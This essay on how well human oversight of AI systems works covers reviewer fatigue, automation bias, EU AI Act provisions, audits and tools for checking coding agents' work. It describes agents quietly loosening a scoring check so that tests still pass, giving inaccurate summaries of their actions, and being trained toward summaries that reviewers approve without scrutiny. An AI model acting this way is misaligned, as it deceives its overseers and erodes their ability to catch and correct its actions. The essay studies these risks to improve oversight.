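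People's tendency to skip explanations is a direct problem for human monitors. An automated monitor can read every line it receives, but it can still misjudge the text, and it depends on the text being informative just as much as a human monitor does. If it sends suspicious cases to a person, that person may skim the alert and its supporting reasons.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. An automated monitor flags nine of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. The human reviewer receives about 109 alerts a day, of which about 100 are false. If the reviewer recognises 60% of the real alerts, the reviewer stops an average of 5.4 harmful actions, although the monitor flagged nine. Letting the monitor block actions by itself would stop all nine, but would also interrupt about 100 harmless actions a day.

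### The case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because a government can justify a flawed system by pointing to the person who is supposed to correct it. This makes it easier for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility.

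Green proposes shifting the burden from individual overseers to institutions, according to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Institutions would have to justify and evaluate the AI systems they want to use, followed by democratic review and approval. This would address a weakness in Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to correct a system but doesn't require anyone to show that they usually do.

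In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires. When an agent does the work, its user gets less practice and knows less about the situation, and so is poorly prepared when something goes wrong. Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. An agent also produces plans, reasoning and results faster than its user can review them.

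They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the system. The next version produces more summaries that are easy to approve, and users examine them even less.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and logs would help. But they reply that using an explanation takes attention and judgement, and that prolonged use of agents wears both down. Explanations can also be wrong, or raise trust when they shouldn't. A better display can't by itself prevent fatigue during a long session or give a reviewer expertise they lack.

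The evidence for this argument is uneven. Anthropic's planted test supports the claim about fatigue, since users refused a dangerous command less often later in a session. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about loss of ability partly on users' own reports and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That doesn't establish that supervising agents makes people worse at catching errors, so the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

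Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) take a more moderate view in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, accepting that a human in the loop can't prevent every accident. They think a well-judged combination of human and technical safeguards offers the best chance of reducing risk. One of their examples shows how little a notice may achieve. US regulators had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software with more prominent alerts and extra checks. Drivers didn't have to read the summary of the update, and videos suggested that they found the instructions easy to ignore. Regulators opened a new investigation in April 2024.

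### What unread reasons are good for

Explanations that nobody reads when a decision is made can still be useful afterwards. A person refused a loan has a strong motive to read their explanation carefully, while the loan officer may see hundreds of them. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues on behalf of European consumer groups that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively.

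An explanation helps people challenge a decision only if someone in authority takes the challenge seriously. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 UK Post Office branch managers. People trusted the system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and preferred to believe that hundreds of managers were involved in theft and fraud.

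Auditors can also learn a lot from a small sample. If 2% of a bank's decisions contain a fault that an auditor would recognise, the chance that a random sample of 200 includes at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If the fault affects only one decision in 1,000, the chance that an audit finds it falls to about 18%. Audits are therefore good at finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones, including rare disasters. After an accident, investigators can go straight to the relevant record, so it doesn't matter how rare the fault is.

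Regulators also have some power to demand explanations. Under the amended AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can order operators of certain AI systems to explain them and to keep relevant data, and its officials can question staff during an inspection. A lender that expects such questions has a reason not to use a model that openly penalises women. This deterrence is plausible, but none of the experiments measured it. In Chan's experiment, many people chose not to see the reasons, which suggests that some lenders might prefer not to see them either.

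These uses depend on accurate records. An agent's inaccurate account can mislead an investigator as easily as a user, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of their actions. These uses also help only after the decision, which is too late to keep a patient from receiving the wrong dose.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to ask people for fewer reviews. Mitchell and colleagues suggest defining what an agent may do without approval, and letting it finish a unit of work before a person reviews the whole batch. Two findings support this indirectly, though neither comes from a test of batch review. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, and pilots who saw a success probability searched less for low-risk aircraft but no less for high-risk ones. Batch review also happens after the agent has acted, which is safer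 for edits to a draft than for payments. And a badly chosen limit would let every harmful action within it go ahead unreviewed.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from the output they approve. Chan's experiment supports this, since people whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to decline the explanation. Following the recommendation requires an extra person, who may know less about the work than the person who requested it.

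Reviewers can also check evidence of what an agent did instead of reading its explanation of why. In Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment, giving reviewers a full log and the user's original instructions reduced approvals of unsafe requests but more than doubled the median decision time. Someone also has to build a log that doesn't depend on the agent's own reports, and reviewers need enough expertise to judge the evidence, as with Han and colleagues' X-ray card.

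*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses fixed rules to group an agent's messages, actions and results by task, and links each item to its source. An AI monitor then reads this evidence and lists the decisions that the user should check. For example, an agent might change how a program scores answers, from requiring an exact match to accepting a similar meaning. Every existing test could still pass, so a developer who trusted the tests would miss the change, even though it alters what the results mean.

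Sun and colleagues tested eight AI models on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The models saw only what had happened before the objection. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.26 and 0.51 at identifying the decision the user objected to when they read the original history, and between 0.28 and 0.52 when they read the organised evidence. Seven of the eight improved, most only modestly. The researchers also applied the tool to five real research tasks, but such examples can't show how much it helps people catch errors.

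Given these scores, an automated first reader would miss many of the decisions a user cares about. It could also make people less careful with whatever it doesn't flag, much as the students in Skitka's study missed events that their automated aid didn't flag. An organisation could have people review a random sample of unflagged cases, but that would bring back some of the work the monitor was supposed to save.

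Another remedy is to count human review as a safeguard only as far as tests show it works. Suppose a safety plan assumes that reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions, so 10% get through. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, the refusal rate in Anthropic's test, then 86.4% get through, more than eight times as many as planned. Other reviewers may do better or worse, so each organisation would need its own figure, or at least one from very similar work.

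The best evidence that this can work comes from airport screening, where screeners' scores on planted images predicted how well they did in covert tests with real prohibited items. The drawbacks are substantial. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a good score. This is another reason to count false alarms as well as catches. A small clinic may also have too few reviews for a reliable result and would have to pool its data with others.

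The AI Act doesn't require deployers to measure their overseers' catch rates, but the European Commission could encourage this without changing the law. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, and could use them to recommend that deployers test their overseers. A deployer that found a low catch rate would then have to restrict what the system can do, add another safeguard, or acknowledge a higher risk.
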